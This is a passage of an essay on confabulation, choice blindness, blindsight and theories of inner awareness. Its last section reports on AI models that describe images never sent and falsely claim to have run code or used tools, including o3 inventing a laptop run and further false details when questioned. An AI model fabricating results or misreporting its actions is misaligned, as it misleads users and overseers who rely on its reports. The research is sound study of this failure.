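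Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided these problems in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005) because they knew what each person had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

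Across 354 such swaps, people noticed only 13% at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. In the other trials, people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

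Unlike P.S., these people had intact brains and had made the choice seconds earlier. This is the best evidence here that ordinary people can invent reasons without noticing, but it does not show how often they do so when nobody is deceiving them. People who have just pointed to a photograph have good reason to trust that the one in their hand is the same. Once they believe this, they will naturally look at it for their reasons, so their mistake about the reasons may come from their mistake about the photograph.

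A later experiment suggests that people can get better access to their reasons. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph trick, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. People detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews. The interview may simply have helped them remember the faces. But if it helped them recall something about how they had chosen, then people do not always have to infer their reasons as an observer would, though they may usually do so.

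### Causes and choices, not current experience

These experiments test little of what people say about their current experience. The shopper was wrong about why she preferred a pair of stockings, but nobody tested whether she was wrong about how they felt in her hand. Someone holding the wrong photograph who says "I like her earrings" may also be right about liking them. The error is in claiming that the earrings explain a choice made a moment before. That claim depends on memory and on a theory of what caused the choice.

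Nisbett and Wilson draw a similar line. They accept that people know their own current sensations, and know more than an observer does about their emotions, evaluations and plans. Carruthers disagrees about plans and judgements, but he also exempts perceptions, images and bodily feelings, which on his view are directly available to the interpreting faculty. His theory requires this exemption because interpretation has to start from something. He can therefore accept that P.S. knew without interpretation that he was seeing a claw. This makes P.S. very different from H.S., who insisted that she could see although she was blind. For the same reason, AI models' invented explanations of their answers are a closer parallel to P.S. than to H.S.

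The boundary is less clear when making a choice involves an experience. If liking one face more than another is itself an experience, a participant who accepted the swapped photograph had recently had an experience that favoured the other face. Either they were not aware of that preference, or they were aware of it and it faded, or it was too slight to make them doubt the photograph in their hand. Only the first possibility would threaten the inner-awareness principle. To tell which is correct, an experimenter would have to ask participants how strongly they feel drawn to each face while they are still looking at both, before they have a choice to explain.

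## What the cases show about theories of inner awareness and first-person authority

Someone who explains a choice by praising the earrings in a photograph they didn't choose is mistaken about why they made the choice, whereas H.S. may have been mistaken about whether she was having a visual experience at all. The cases also differ in which step between stimulus and report failed, and identifying that step often depends on whether the person had the experience in question.

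| Case | What the person's statement is about | Was the experience present? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.S., blind, who said she saw scissors | A current experience and its source | Yes, if she had imagery. No, if she confabulated. Yes on higher-order theory, even with no visual state. | Judging where an image came from, or judging that there was an experience, or inner awareness itself |
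| People who do not notice losing colour or half their visual field | What is missing, compared with the past | Usually not, for the part they lost | Registering a mismatch with normal sight, or judging what it means |
| GY, who denied seeing patterns he guessed correctly | The absence of an experience | Yes, faintly, on Phillips's reading. No, for static patterns, on Michel and Lau's. | The report, because of a strict criterion, or the step from stimulus to experience, in which case his denial was right |
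| P4, who at first reported nothing on his blind side | The absence of an experience | Yes, for some patterns | Judging that his sensations were relevant |
| The man who named faces and said he was blind | The absence of an experience | Probably, unless he recognised the faces unconsciously | Judging his own experience, or the step from stimulus to experience |
| C.C., paralysed, who said she had touched a finger | A movement | Perhaps an illusory sensation of moving | Checking the movement against feedback, and revising a belief |
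| F.B., who felt touches on "her niece's" hand | Whose hand it was | Yes, when she reported a touch. Otherwise unclear. | Recognising the hand as hers |
| The patient with depersonalisation | Whose pain it was | Yes | The sense of owning the pain |
| P.S., who explained why he chose a shovel | The cause of an action | He experienced the snow scene if he was one subject. If there were two, the one who spoke did not. | Information did not reach speech, and an inference filled the gap |
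| People handed the wrong photograph | The reason for a choice | Perhaps a felt preference for the other face | Noticing the swap, and then explaining the choice |

Only H.S., GY, P4 and the man who named faces made claims about whether they were having a visual experience, so their cases bear most directly on the inner-awareness principle. Phillips's reading of GY has some support from another patient, GR. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual findings of blindsight with GR, but a third experiment suggested that GR's correct answers came from severely degraded conscious vision. If so, GR's case, like P4's, would show that a denial can be wrong, but not that the patient was unaware of the experience.

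None of these cases refutes the principle, but they are not a very strong test of it, because none of the patients had damage known to affect only inner awareness.

### What should happen when a monitor breaks

A monitor is a process that tracks another process and passes the result on to judgement, report or control. Suppose a person's visual cortex works normally, but damage has disabled the monitor that tracks their visual states.

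- On higher-order theory, the person would lose visual experience but not visual processing. They might guess well and truthfully say that they see nothing. If the monitor misfired instead of falling silent, they would have whatever experience it represented them as having.
- On the traditional self-representational theory, the experience would also go if the damage removed the self-representation, because that is part of the experience. But a misfiring monitor could not create an experience on its own.
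- On acquaintance theory, inner awareness does not come from a separate monitor. The damage could affect only judgement and report, so the person might deny an experience they were still aware of.
- First-order theorists would also expect the experience to survive, whether or not the person remained aware of it.

A patient who guesses well but reports no experience therefore fits all four theories. To choose among them, researchers need to find the monitor and see whether damage to it changes what people experience.

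### Kozuch's argument from prefrontal damage

Most researchers who have looked for the source of higher-order states expect to find it in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to planning, working memory and judgements about one's own performance. Many favour its dorsolateral part, on the upper outer side. In *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, Kozuch (2013) argues that damage there does not have the effect higher-order theory predicts.

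The argument depends on how large the effect should be, which Kozuch (2021), in *Underwhelming force*, works out in more detail:

1. A visual state is conscious only if a higher-order state represents it.
2. Visual experience contains a great many details, such as colour, shape and distance at each of many points. Each needs its own higher-order state, or its own part of a complex one.
3. Damage to the area that produces higher-order states leaves a person with fewer of them.
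4. Losing a higher-order state removes a detail from experience without putting another in its place.
5. So even mild damage should remove many details.

To support the fourth step, Kozuch imagines a creature with a single conscious state, an experience of red, that depends on a single higher-order state. If the creature loses the higher-order state, it stops experiencing anything, rather than starting to experience green. Likewise, a person who lost a tenth of their higher-order states would have gaps in their vision, similar to patches of blindness or colour loss. The gaps would probably be scattered and keep changing, because prefrontal neurons take part in different representations at different times.

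Prefrontal patients do not seem to have such gaps. In 1949, Heath and colleagues examined 23 psychiatric patients before and after surgeons removed parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Three of them had lost the dorsolateral part. The researchers tested the patients with letter charts and checked for blind spots by moving small white objects in front of a black screen in a candle-lit room. They found no loss of sharpness, colour vision or visual field, and no patient said that their vision had changed. Another patient, who lost most of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, became childlike and much more boastful. A book about him quotes him at length, but in it he never mentions a change in how things looked.

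This evidence is weaker than it seems, because it is unclear what an eye test measures. Kozuch argues that a person may be able to report a letter without representing themselves as seeing it. But then someone with a healthy visual cortex and no higher-order states might read the whole chart without any visual experience, and the test would miss the loss that the theory predicts. If reading the chart requires higher-order states, the patients who passed must still have had some. Kozuch has a good answer to this second possibility. A partly damaged system could still produce some reports, but it should leave many gaps.

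The main evidence on the first possibility is that the patients did not complain. As Kozuch acknowledges, people who lose half their visual field (hemianopia) often don't complain either. Gaps that moved would be harder to overlook than a stable blind area, but damage to a monitor might also make people worse at noticing them. Kozuch replies that prefrontal damage is unlikely to disable introspection completely. That seems right, but people with hemianopia can also introspect, and they still often fail to complain.

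Higher-order theorists can also say that other brain areas make up for the damage. Kozuch answers that a backup would have to duplicate nearly all the lost states, which would be wasteful. Adults also rarely recover fully from brain damage, and the prefrontal patients still had trouble planning and controlling their behaviour. Michel suggests in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* that the contents of consciousness could be distributed throughout the prefrontal cortex. A small lesion might then do little harm, but this does not explain the case of the patient who lost most of the region. Gennaro proposes that the relevant higher-order states arise outside the prefrontal cortex. This would make the surgical evidence irrelevant, but he needs to identify another area where damage does remove experience.

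A study of monkeys comes closer to showing the predicted loss. As LeDoux and colleagues recount, Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal and parietal cortex on one side and cut off the visual cortex from these regions on the other. The monkeys behaved as if they were blind, although they still had visual cortex. But the operation also damaged parietal areas that help to direct attention and action. A general failure to act on what they saw may explain the result better, because higher-order theory would predict that monkeys without visual experience could still use some visual information, as patients with blindsight do.

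### Twenty milliseconds, and a disputed brain-stimulation effect

Higher-order theorists have cited studies in which prefrontal damage did change what people said they saw. In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) showed people a single character, the target, followed by a mask of four characters arranged in a cross. When the mask appears soon enough after the target, people do not report seeing the target, an effect called visual masking. Patients with prefrontal damage needed a gap about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people did to report seeing the target. On a higher-order interpretation, the damage sometimes prevented the state that would have made the target conscious.

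Kozuch argues that the patients lost little of their visual experience. They still saw the mask and the background, with their colours and distances. At most, they lost the shape and identity of one briefly shown character, whereas higher-order theory predicts a widespread loss. Kozuch concludes only that the study fails to support the theory, not that it refutes it.

This count assumes that damage removes higher-order states outright. If damage slightly weakened all of them instead, strong stimuli would still become conscious and only borderline ones would fail to. Higher-order theory would then predict a small shift in the threshold. Kozuch's argument does not rule out this possibility, but allowing for it means that the theory can accommodate both large and small effects.

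The patients' prefrontal damage affected their reports more than their ability to identify the target, which suggests that they did not simply have poorer vision. But once Del Cul and colleagues took into account whether people said they had seen the target, the patients were about as accurate as healthy people. If the patients had processed the target normally and only failed to become aware of it, or to report it, they should have guessed "unseen" targets more accurately than healthy people did. The damage may therefore have weakened the visual signal as well. The prefrontal cortex sends signals back to visual areas, so it could influence what people see without being the source of their awareness.

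Rounis and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses through the skull to temporarily reduce activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of healthy people. The participants looked at two masked shapes, said which was on which side, and rated how clear the shapes were compared with other trials. After the stimulation, they identified the shapes as well as before but rated them as less clear, and their ratings predicted less well whether they had answered correctly. Kozuch replies that the mask appeared where the shapes had been, so even someone who missed a shape would have seen something else there.

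A higher-order theorist can answer that the pulses made a higher-order state misrepresent the shape. Kozuch objects that masking probably weakens or removes the visual representation of the target, so awareness of the mask alone would be accurate.

The effect is uncertain. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues tried to reproduce it in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (2017) and found no impairment. Peters and coauthors replied that Bor and colleagues had changed the design too much for the study to be strictly a replication. Results from later experiments have been mixed. Even if the effect is real, the pulses may have made people worse at judging what they saw without changing how it looked, because a clarity rating is a judgement.

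Michel reviews many other studies and concludes that the prefrontal cortex plays a significant role in consciousness. In one study, magnetic stimulation of a lower part of the frontal cortex made people switch less often between two ways of seeing an ambiguous image. But Michel leaves open whether prefrontal activity is part of the conscious perception or only helps to select it. For higher-order theory to be right, that activity must be more than a cause of changes in visual areas.

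### Can people be aware of a state that does not exist?

A monitor might also signal a state that is not there. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, 2022) uses an earlier philosopher's distinction between mild misrepresentation, in which a person is inaccurately aware of a state they are in, and radical misrepresentation, in which the state does not exist. These match the inaccurate and empty cases of higher-order theory. Rosenthal thinks the boundary is arbitrary because, if a person in a red visual state is aware of it as blue, we could equally well say they are aware of a blue state that does not exist.

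Kirkeby-Hinrup argues that misrepresentation is likely because of how brains work. Both sides accept that brains produce conscious states and that damage can corrupt what brains do. A signal may degrade on its way between areas, or an area may process it wrongly. Nothing seems to rule out such faults producing a false higher-order state.

This makes false higher-order states plausible, but opponents can say that a person who had such a state without the visual state would experience nothing. Kirkeby-Hinrup finds that reply less consistent with what we know about the brain. But the argument from corruption does not settle the matter, because a fault could destroy an experience instead of producing a false one.

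Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, look for actual examples in rare cases of Charles Bonnet syndrome that follow damage to the primary visual cortex. Unlike H.S., these patients know that their hallucinations are not real, so there is little reason to doubt that they have visual experiences. Ned Block, a critic of higher-order theory, has favoured the view that conscious vision requires signals to return to the primary visual cortex. If that is right, these patients are not in the visual states they seem to be in, and a higher-order state must be producing the experience.

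The natural reply is that other visual areas can produce the hallucinations. Lau and Brown accept that no patient had lost the entire visual cortex, and think first-order theorists would do better to locate conscious vision in these other areas. But they ask what makes activity there conscious, since similar activity can occur unconsciously. That is a fair question for Block, but it does not show that the patients lack visual states. The hallucinations are good evidence against one view about where visual experience arises, but only weak evidence that experience can occur without any visual state.

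Lau and Brown also cite experiments in which Rahnev and colleagues showed healthy people stronger patterns in places they were not attending to than in places they were. This made people equally sensitive to the patterns in both places, but they said "yes, I see it" more often in the unattended places. The explanation is that inattention makes the brain's signal more variable, while people use the same criterion for both places.

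Suppose that, at an attended place, the noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a pattern raises the average to 1.5. At an unattended place, the standard deviation is 1.5, and a stronger pattern raises the average from 0 to 2.25. Sensitivity, the increase in the average divided by the standard deviation, is 1.5 in both places. With a criterion of 2, the person says "yes" to 31% of the patterns at the attended place and 57% at the unattended one. The false alarm rate is about 2% at the attended place and 9% at the unattended one.

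Lau and Brown take this as a sign that people can experience more than their visual states support. They count setting the criterion as a higher-order process because it depends on how the brain's own signals vary. But a criterion can also affect only what people report, as in the dispute over GY. Lau and Brown answer that visibility ratings rose too and that feedback did not remove the effect. These results make a deliberate reporting strategy unlikely, but they do not make an automatic bias in judgement unlikely.

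Block also objects to the inner-awareness principle itself. If someone had an experience with no visual state behind it, the only state that could be conscious would be the higher-order one. The person is not aware of that state, so the principle would be false. Rosenthal replies that the person is aware of a non-existent visual state, much as you can think about a letter that no one wrote. Brown prefers to say that the experience is the higher-order state. This avoids calling a non-existent state conscious, but it changes the principle. An experience would then be a person's awareness of a state, and the person would not have to be aware of the experience itself.

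Lau and Brown also consider a compromise, on which the higher-order state determines how vivid an experience is and points to a visual state for the details. Without the visual state, a person would have a sense of seeing a colour but no particular colour. H.S. fits this view fairly well, since she thought there was writing on the exercise book but could not say what it was. However, imagery can be just as vague. The patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome name specific objects, so on this view they must still have some visual states, and their hallucinations are not empty cases.

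### Kidd's disjunctive self-representational theory

If inner awareness can be illusory, it seems a poor foundation for first-person authority. Kidd (2014), in *The idols of inner-sense*, tries to defend that authority while accepting that such illusions occur.

Kidd's example is a dental patient who is fully anaesthetised but seems to feel a searing pain when the drilling begins. The apparent pain vanishes once the dentist reassures the patient. Kidd concludes that the patient's inner awareness itself was false. Kidd finds it implausible that the patient misjudged a feeling of vibration, because the patient was not wondering how to classify a puzzling sensation.

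An anaesthetic in the jaw does not show that someone who reports a toothache feels no pain. It blocks signals from the tooth, but it does not stop the brain from producing pain without them, and amputees can feel pain where a leg used to be. Similarly, a lesion removes the usual source of visual experience in Charles Bonnet syndrome, but this does not show that the experience is missing.

If inner illusions occur, Kidd's theory explains them as failures of a capacity. When the capacity succeeds, a person's awareness of a state could not exist without that state, so the awareness has to be accurate. When it fails, the awareness does not depend on the state and may be false. The two kinds of awareness can seem exactly alike. Macpherson makes a similar distinction between introspective judgements, but Kidd applies it to the awareness that makes a state conscious. H.S. could therefore be having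 a visual experience even if her inner awareness was illusory.

Kidd connects authority with how people justify what they say about their experience. If you claim that the president is on holiday and someone asks how you know, you can't answer by repeating the claim. But if someone asks how you know that you have a headache, you can only say that you have one, and that seems to be enough. People also find it much harder to take seriously the idea that they are wrong about all their current experiences than that they are wrong about the whole outside world.

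Kidd argues that higher-order theory cannot justify this confidence. On that theory, an accurate awareness of pain and a false one are the same kind of state, with different causes. So the awareness never guarantees that there is a pain, and all of a person's beliefs about their experiences could be false while everything seemed the same to them. On Kidd's own theory, a successful awareness of pain does guarantee that there is a pain.

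Higher-order theorists can reply that Kidd misdescribes what people would be wrong about. On Rosenthal's view, a person whose higher-order state represents them as seeing red has an experience like seeing red. They may be wrong about the visual state behind the experience, but not about what the experience is like. This preserves much of what people ordinarily claim to know. Another possible reply is that our confidence is itself an illusion. Kidd answers that if two theories explain everything else equally well, we should prefer the one that preserves common sense.

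Kidd's theory also has a gap. On this theory, successful awareness guarantees the truth, but someone's awareness could still fail every time. Kidd accepts that a person may be unable to tell success from failure, but replies that a successful case still provides everything needed for knowledge. That may answer a sceptic who thinks even our best cases fall short of knowledge, but it does not help a listener decide whether to believe H.S.

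A critic can also ask why successful awareness has to differ in kind from failed awareness. On Kidd's theory, a failed awareness is enough to produce an experience, so the same sort of awareness should be enough in ordinary cases too. The dependence then seems to explain only people's knowledge, not their experience, and the theory would differ from higher-order theory less than Kidd intends.

### The case against constant awareness as the source of authority

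The clinical cases suggest an argument that does not depend on any one theory of inner awareness:

1. Constant inner awareness can explain first-person authority by itself only if people's confident statements about their current experience come from that awareness, and if being aware of an experience is enough for them to state it correctly.
2. People can confidently say that they are having an experience when there is none for them to be aware of.
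3. People can have an experience and be aware of it, but say that they are having none.
4. People can make either mistake without noticing anything wrong.
5. So what people say also depends on how they judge and report their experience, and these processes can fail without warning.
6. Therefore constant inner awareness does not explain first-person authority by itself.

The second premise relies on the case of H.S., which supports it only if she confabulated. If she had imagery, she was aware of a real experience and mistook its source. The patient with hemianopia who claims a full view of the room supports the related point that people are confident about the extent of their experience even when awareness of each part does not tell them where the experience stops.

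P4 provides better evidence for the third premise, since he left out sensations that he could later remember. He had been told to report what he saw or sensed, so he wasn't just using the word "see" strictly. But this was more a mistake about what to report than a considered denial of experience. The man who named faces would be a more striking example if he was aware of what he saw.

The evidence for the fourth premise is that H.S. rejected the suggestion that she was remembering an image and that P4 was surprised by his results. P.S. and the people with the wrong photographs show the same lack of warning more clearly, but they were explaining their choices. C.C. does not directly support any premise, because her examiner asked what her arm had done, not how it felt.

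A defender will most likely reject the first premise as too demanding. Eyesight explains how people know what is on a table, even though it can fail and people can misdescribe what they see. Inner awareness could explain authority in the same way, by supplying what people need in normal circumstances. This is a good reply, and it means that the argument does not show inner awareness to be irrelevant. But a defender who makes it gives up the idea that awareness alone explains authority.

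It also leaves open whether the awareness has to be constant. People who could become aware of an experience whenever someone asked could answer most questions about it just as well as people who were constantly aware of it. Stoljar's rational agents can form true beliefs about their conscious states without first being aware of them. Constant awareness would help people answer questions about an experience they were not attending to, as P4 did. His memory suggests that he was aware of the sensations when they occurred, but it cannot show that everyone is aware of every experience.

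### Does the fault always lie in judgement?

A defender of constant inner awareness can accept all these mistakes and attribute them to the step from awareness to judgement, or to the report. On this view, P4 dismissed sensations he was aware of, and H.S. either misjudged her imagery or made a judgement without drawing on inner awareness.

There is independent evidence that this step can fail. Kozuch cites a study by Fleming and colleagues in which patients with prefrontal damage chose which of two circles contained more dots. They were worse than other people at judging how confident to be in their choices. Klingbeil and colleagues found that people who were unaware of their hemianopia trusted their early guesses too much in a word game that had nothing to do with sight.

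But a general fault in judgement cannot explain why Anton's patient knew about her trouble with words but not about her blindness. The defender has to propose more specific faults, perhaps one in judgements about sight and another in judgements about movement. That is plausible if people use different brain systems to judge different experiences, as Bayne suggests. But proposing separate faults also makes the defence harder to test, because a patient's good judgement about one thing no longer shows that they can judge another.

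The defence weakens first-person authority. Even if inner awareness is perfectly accurate, speakers sometimes misjudge what they are aware of, and listeners have access only to what speakers say. How far listeners should trust a report then depends on how well people judge experiences of that kind. People probably judge a strong pain well and the limits of their visual field badly, so first-person authority would vary with the kind of experience.

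The word "always" is the weak part of the defence, because if a defender may assume a fault in judgement whenever a patient's report is wrong, no case could count as evidence against constant awareness. To avoid this, the defender should expect other signs of the fault, such as poor confidence judgements about similar experiences, or better reports when the patient understands the question.

Suppose a patient like the man who named faces showed strong evidence of detailed visual experience on his impaired side, but could not describe, match or remember anything that appeared to him there. If he could still accurately judge faint stimuli on his good side, as well as sounds and touches, the defender would have to assume a fault that affected only his experiences on the impaired side and left no other trace. It would be simpler to say that he was not aware of those experiences. The defender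 could still deny that he had them, but would need a reason other than the inner-awareness principle.

Prefrontal patients could provide a more practical test. Researchers could repeat the masking experiment and ask the patients to report any sensation at all, as Kronemer and colleagues did with P4, with blank trials to catch false alarms. If the 20-millisecond difference disappeared, the patients had probably been aware of the targets but failed to report them. If the difference remained no matter how the researchers asked, and the patients guessed unusually well about targets they denied seeing, a fault in reporting would be much less likely. The damage would probably have affected their awareness or their experience, though first-order and higher-order theorists would still disagree about which.

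## AI models that report images and actions that never occurred

Researchers can only infer from behaviour and brain scans what information still reaches a patient, but they can control an AI model's input exactly. They can ask a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, about an image they never sent, or give a model a broken tool and read what it reports. Models often respond as if the image had arrived or the tool had worked.

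Three faults could produce these false reports:

1. Nothing in the model's processing marks the image or result as missing.
2. Something marks it as missing, but this has no effect on the answer.
3. Training rewarded confident answers more than admissions that the model could not answer.

The third fault could cause either of the others. A model trained this way might never develop a signal for missing inputs, or might develop one that its answers do not reflect.

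### Questions about images that were never sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions covered 20 subjects. One asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

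Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They used GPT-5 to judge the answers, and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. This method could overstate the rate a little, because a confident answer from general knowledge would count even if it described no image.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the same models did when programmers accessed them directly. But when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1", the apps did about as badly as the directly accessed models.

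In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. It named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the test does not measure how often a patient who forgot to attach a photograph would get a false alarm.

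OpenAI has tested its models by asking them about scientific charts that it had removed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did much better than the reasoning model o3, but the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1. The table gives the share of responses from each model's reasoning version that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
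|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chart | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% with a flexible answer format, 89% with a strict one |
| Browsing tool that fails | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle or no solution | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the earlier document, and OpenAI may have changed the tests before publishing the later one. "Deceptive" means that the response misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. In samples of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the deception rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so a model can become less deceptive overall and still get worse at noticing a missing image.

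### Why models describe missing images

Some evidence suggests that models often have no working signal that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their images. They either did not mention this or told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. The model was less accurate when it was told. On one set of questions covering 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 and worse in five. If the model had already been treating the image as missing, the warning should have made little difference. But the instruction to guess could also have lowered its accuracy by making it answer less carefully.

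Other evidence suggests that capable models can detect when an image is unsuitable for a question but normally answer anyway. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models with images that matched the question, unrelated images and plain black ones. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 confidently answered about 76% of the questions with an unsuitable image, and GPT-5.4 about 97%. When the prompt also asked for a classification of the image, these two models wrongly accepted only about 15% and 24% of the unsuitable images, respectively. Results for the weaker models varied widely, and one accepted every unsuitable image even when asked to classify them.

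The two measures differ slightly, because the first counts confident answers and the second counts wrong classifications. Still, the strong models could clearly obtain the information they needed. The request may have led them to work it out for the first time, so the result does not show that they already had a signal and failed to use it. P4's case raised a similar question, because he reported sensations on his blind side only after the researchers questioned him differently. His memory of earlier sensations helped to answer that question, but these tests provide no equivalent evidence about the models.

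GPT-5.2's results also suggest that the model has a signal that does not affect its answer. The prompt "Only output an integer" leaves no permitted way to report that the chart is missing. OpenAI concluded that the model prioritized following the instruction. This explains only part of the problem, because GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time when the format was flexible, and strict formats made almost no difference to GPT-5.1.

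In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They compared each model's answers with and without the image. If the two answers were nearly the same, they classed the answer given with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they classed the answer given with the image as genuine. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two classes using the model's internal activity.

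For radiology questions, the probe was right about 72% to 75% of the time when it judged one answer, and 96% to 97% when it compared two matched answers. A classifier that used only the words of the answers did worse. So the models' internal activity carries information related to whether an answer depends on the image. But the researchers recorded this activity while an image was present, so they did not find a signal for a missing image. They also did not test whether changing the activity would change the answers.

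Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two sources. A model may build up internal information about an image that is not there, or it may answer from patterns in the text without representing any image. If they are right, filtering the training data to remove questions that give away their answers should help with the second source but not the first.

Training probably contributes, because models can often answer correctly without the image. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions of the same kind, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. If a model can earn rewards from the text alone, training does little to make it check whether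 an image is present.

OpenAI tried to reverse this pressure. It gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The drop from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 suggests that this worked, but the models also differ in other ways, and the test closely resembled the training. GPT-5 still described missing images in Asadi and colleagues' study. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, only one with the reward, and test both on unfamiliar kinds of missing input.

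### Actions that never took place

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often reported running code when it had not. According to a summary on SegmentFault, o3 reported that it had run a program on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. It also gave the laptop's memory and software versions. When the testers questioned such claims, o3 generated further false details to justify them. Transluce found similar behaviour in other OpenAI models, including o1. Because Transluce generated many of the test conversations automatically to find failures, the examples can't be used to estimate how common such claims are in ordinary use.

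*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes real conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code, or falsely claimed to have visited a link or set a reminder. Some users challenged these claims, but others did not comment.

Newer studies measure such failures more systematically. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that the share of unsuccessful runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. The software that connects a model to its tools was partly responsible. In 462 of 469 unsuccessful runs in which a commercial model used no tool, the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The software read the final answer first and ended the run, so the tool never ran and the answer gave the result the model had predicted.

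This looks like the comparator explanation of C.C., the paralysed woman who said she had touched a finger. In both cases a predicted result takes the place of feedback. But C.C. could have looked at her arm, whereas these models had no result to check when they wrote their answers. One of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, used its tools in 93.5% of runs with different software, up from 61%, so the failure depends on the whole system and not just the model.

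### Missing errors and ignored errors

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a missing signal can cause false reports. The researchers gave a model replies from tools that had failed. When the reply was labelled as an error, the model invented a value at most 1.2% of the time. When the reply was labelled "ok" but withheld the value for lack of permission, the model invented one 30% to 47% of the time, depending on the prompt. When an "ok" reply contained no result, the rate was 5% to 8%. The model could therefore sometimes detect a failure without an error label, but it was much more reliable with one.

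A model can receive an error message and still fail to report it. In the browsing test that OpenAI describes, every call to the tool returns an error, yet o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time. GPT-5 did much better after training that included broken tools, which suggests that rewards affect whether a model reports such errors.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can also help separate the faults. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the output of a program and insisted that it carry out every step as written. They report that on difficult requests like this, the written reasoning often shows that a model is claiming to have done something it has not. If a model writes in its reasoning that it skipped the steps but claims in its answer that it followed them, the information was available but did not reach the answer. Halstead and Westover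 suggest that this mismatch could result from how OpenAI trains models to reason about its written policies, though they also propose other explanations.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found less evidence of deliberate deception. AI Digest ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and saw many self-serving falsehoods, but never saw a model state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. This is compatible with Halstead and Westover's finding, because a model can write that it skipped a step without writing that it plans to deceive anyone. The lack of a stated intention is also weak evidence against deliberate deception, since the written reasoning may leave out much of what produced the answer.

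Transluce suggested another way a signal can be lost. OpenAI's reasoning models do not keep their earlier reasoning from one message to the next, so if a user later asks how o3 found a prime number, o3 no longer has the text it used to find it. It then has to construct an account from the conversation, and a plausible one may describe what a human programmer would have done. This could explain o3's claim about the laptop. It explains less well why a model would claim to have run code in its first answer. Transluce also considered another possible cause, training that rewards correct results regardless of how the model reached them.

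### What the models and patients share

H.S. and a model that describes a missing image both lack an input, fail to detect that it is missing, and produce a report that would have suited it. This similarity does not show whether the model has experiences. We have reason to believe that H.S. could hear and feel, and we can ask whether she also had visual imagery. If a probe finds information about a non-existent image in a model's activity, that does not show that the model experiences an image, and finding no such information would not show that it experiences nothing.

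According to the account of unnoticed visual loss, a person can notice that something is missing because they expect it to be there. The model may also lack this kind of expectation. Someone who goes blind has had a lifetime of sight, but a model receives many messages without images, so a missing image may not conflict with anything it expects. Words like "this chest X-ray" could create an expectation for one conversation, but they also imply that the image is there, so the model may describe an X-ray instead of detecting an error.

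Healthy people who accepted the wrong photograph as their own choice may be a closer comparison. They had good reason to trust the experimenter, and a model given the line "Number of attachments: 1" also receives false information from a source that is usually right. The comparison is limited because these people were actually looking at a photograph.

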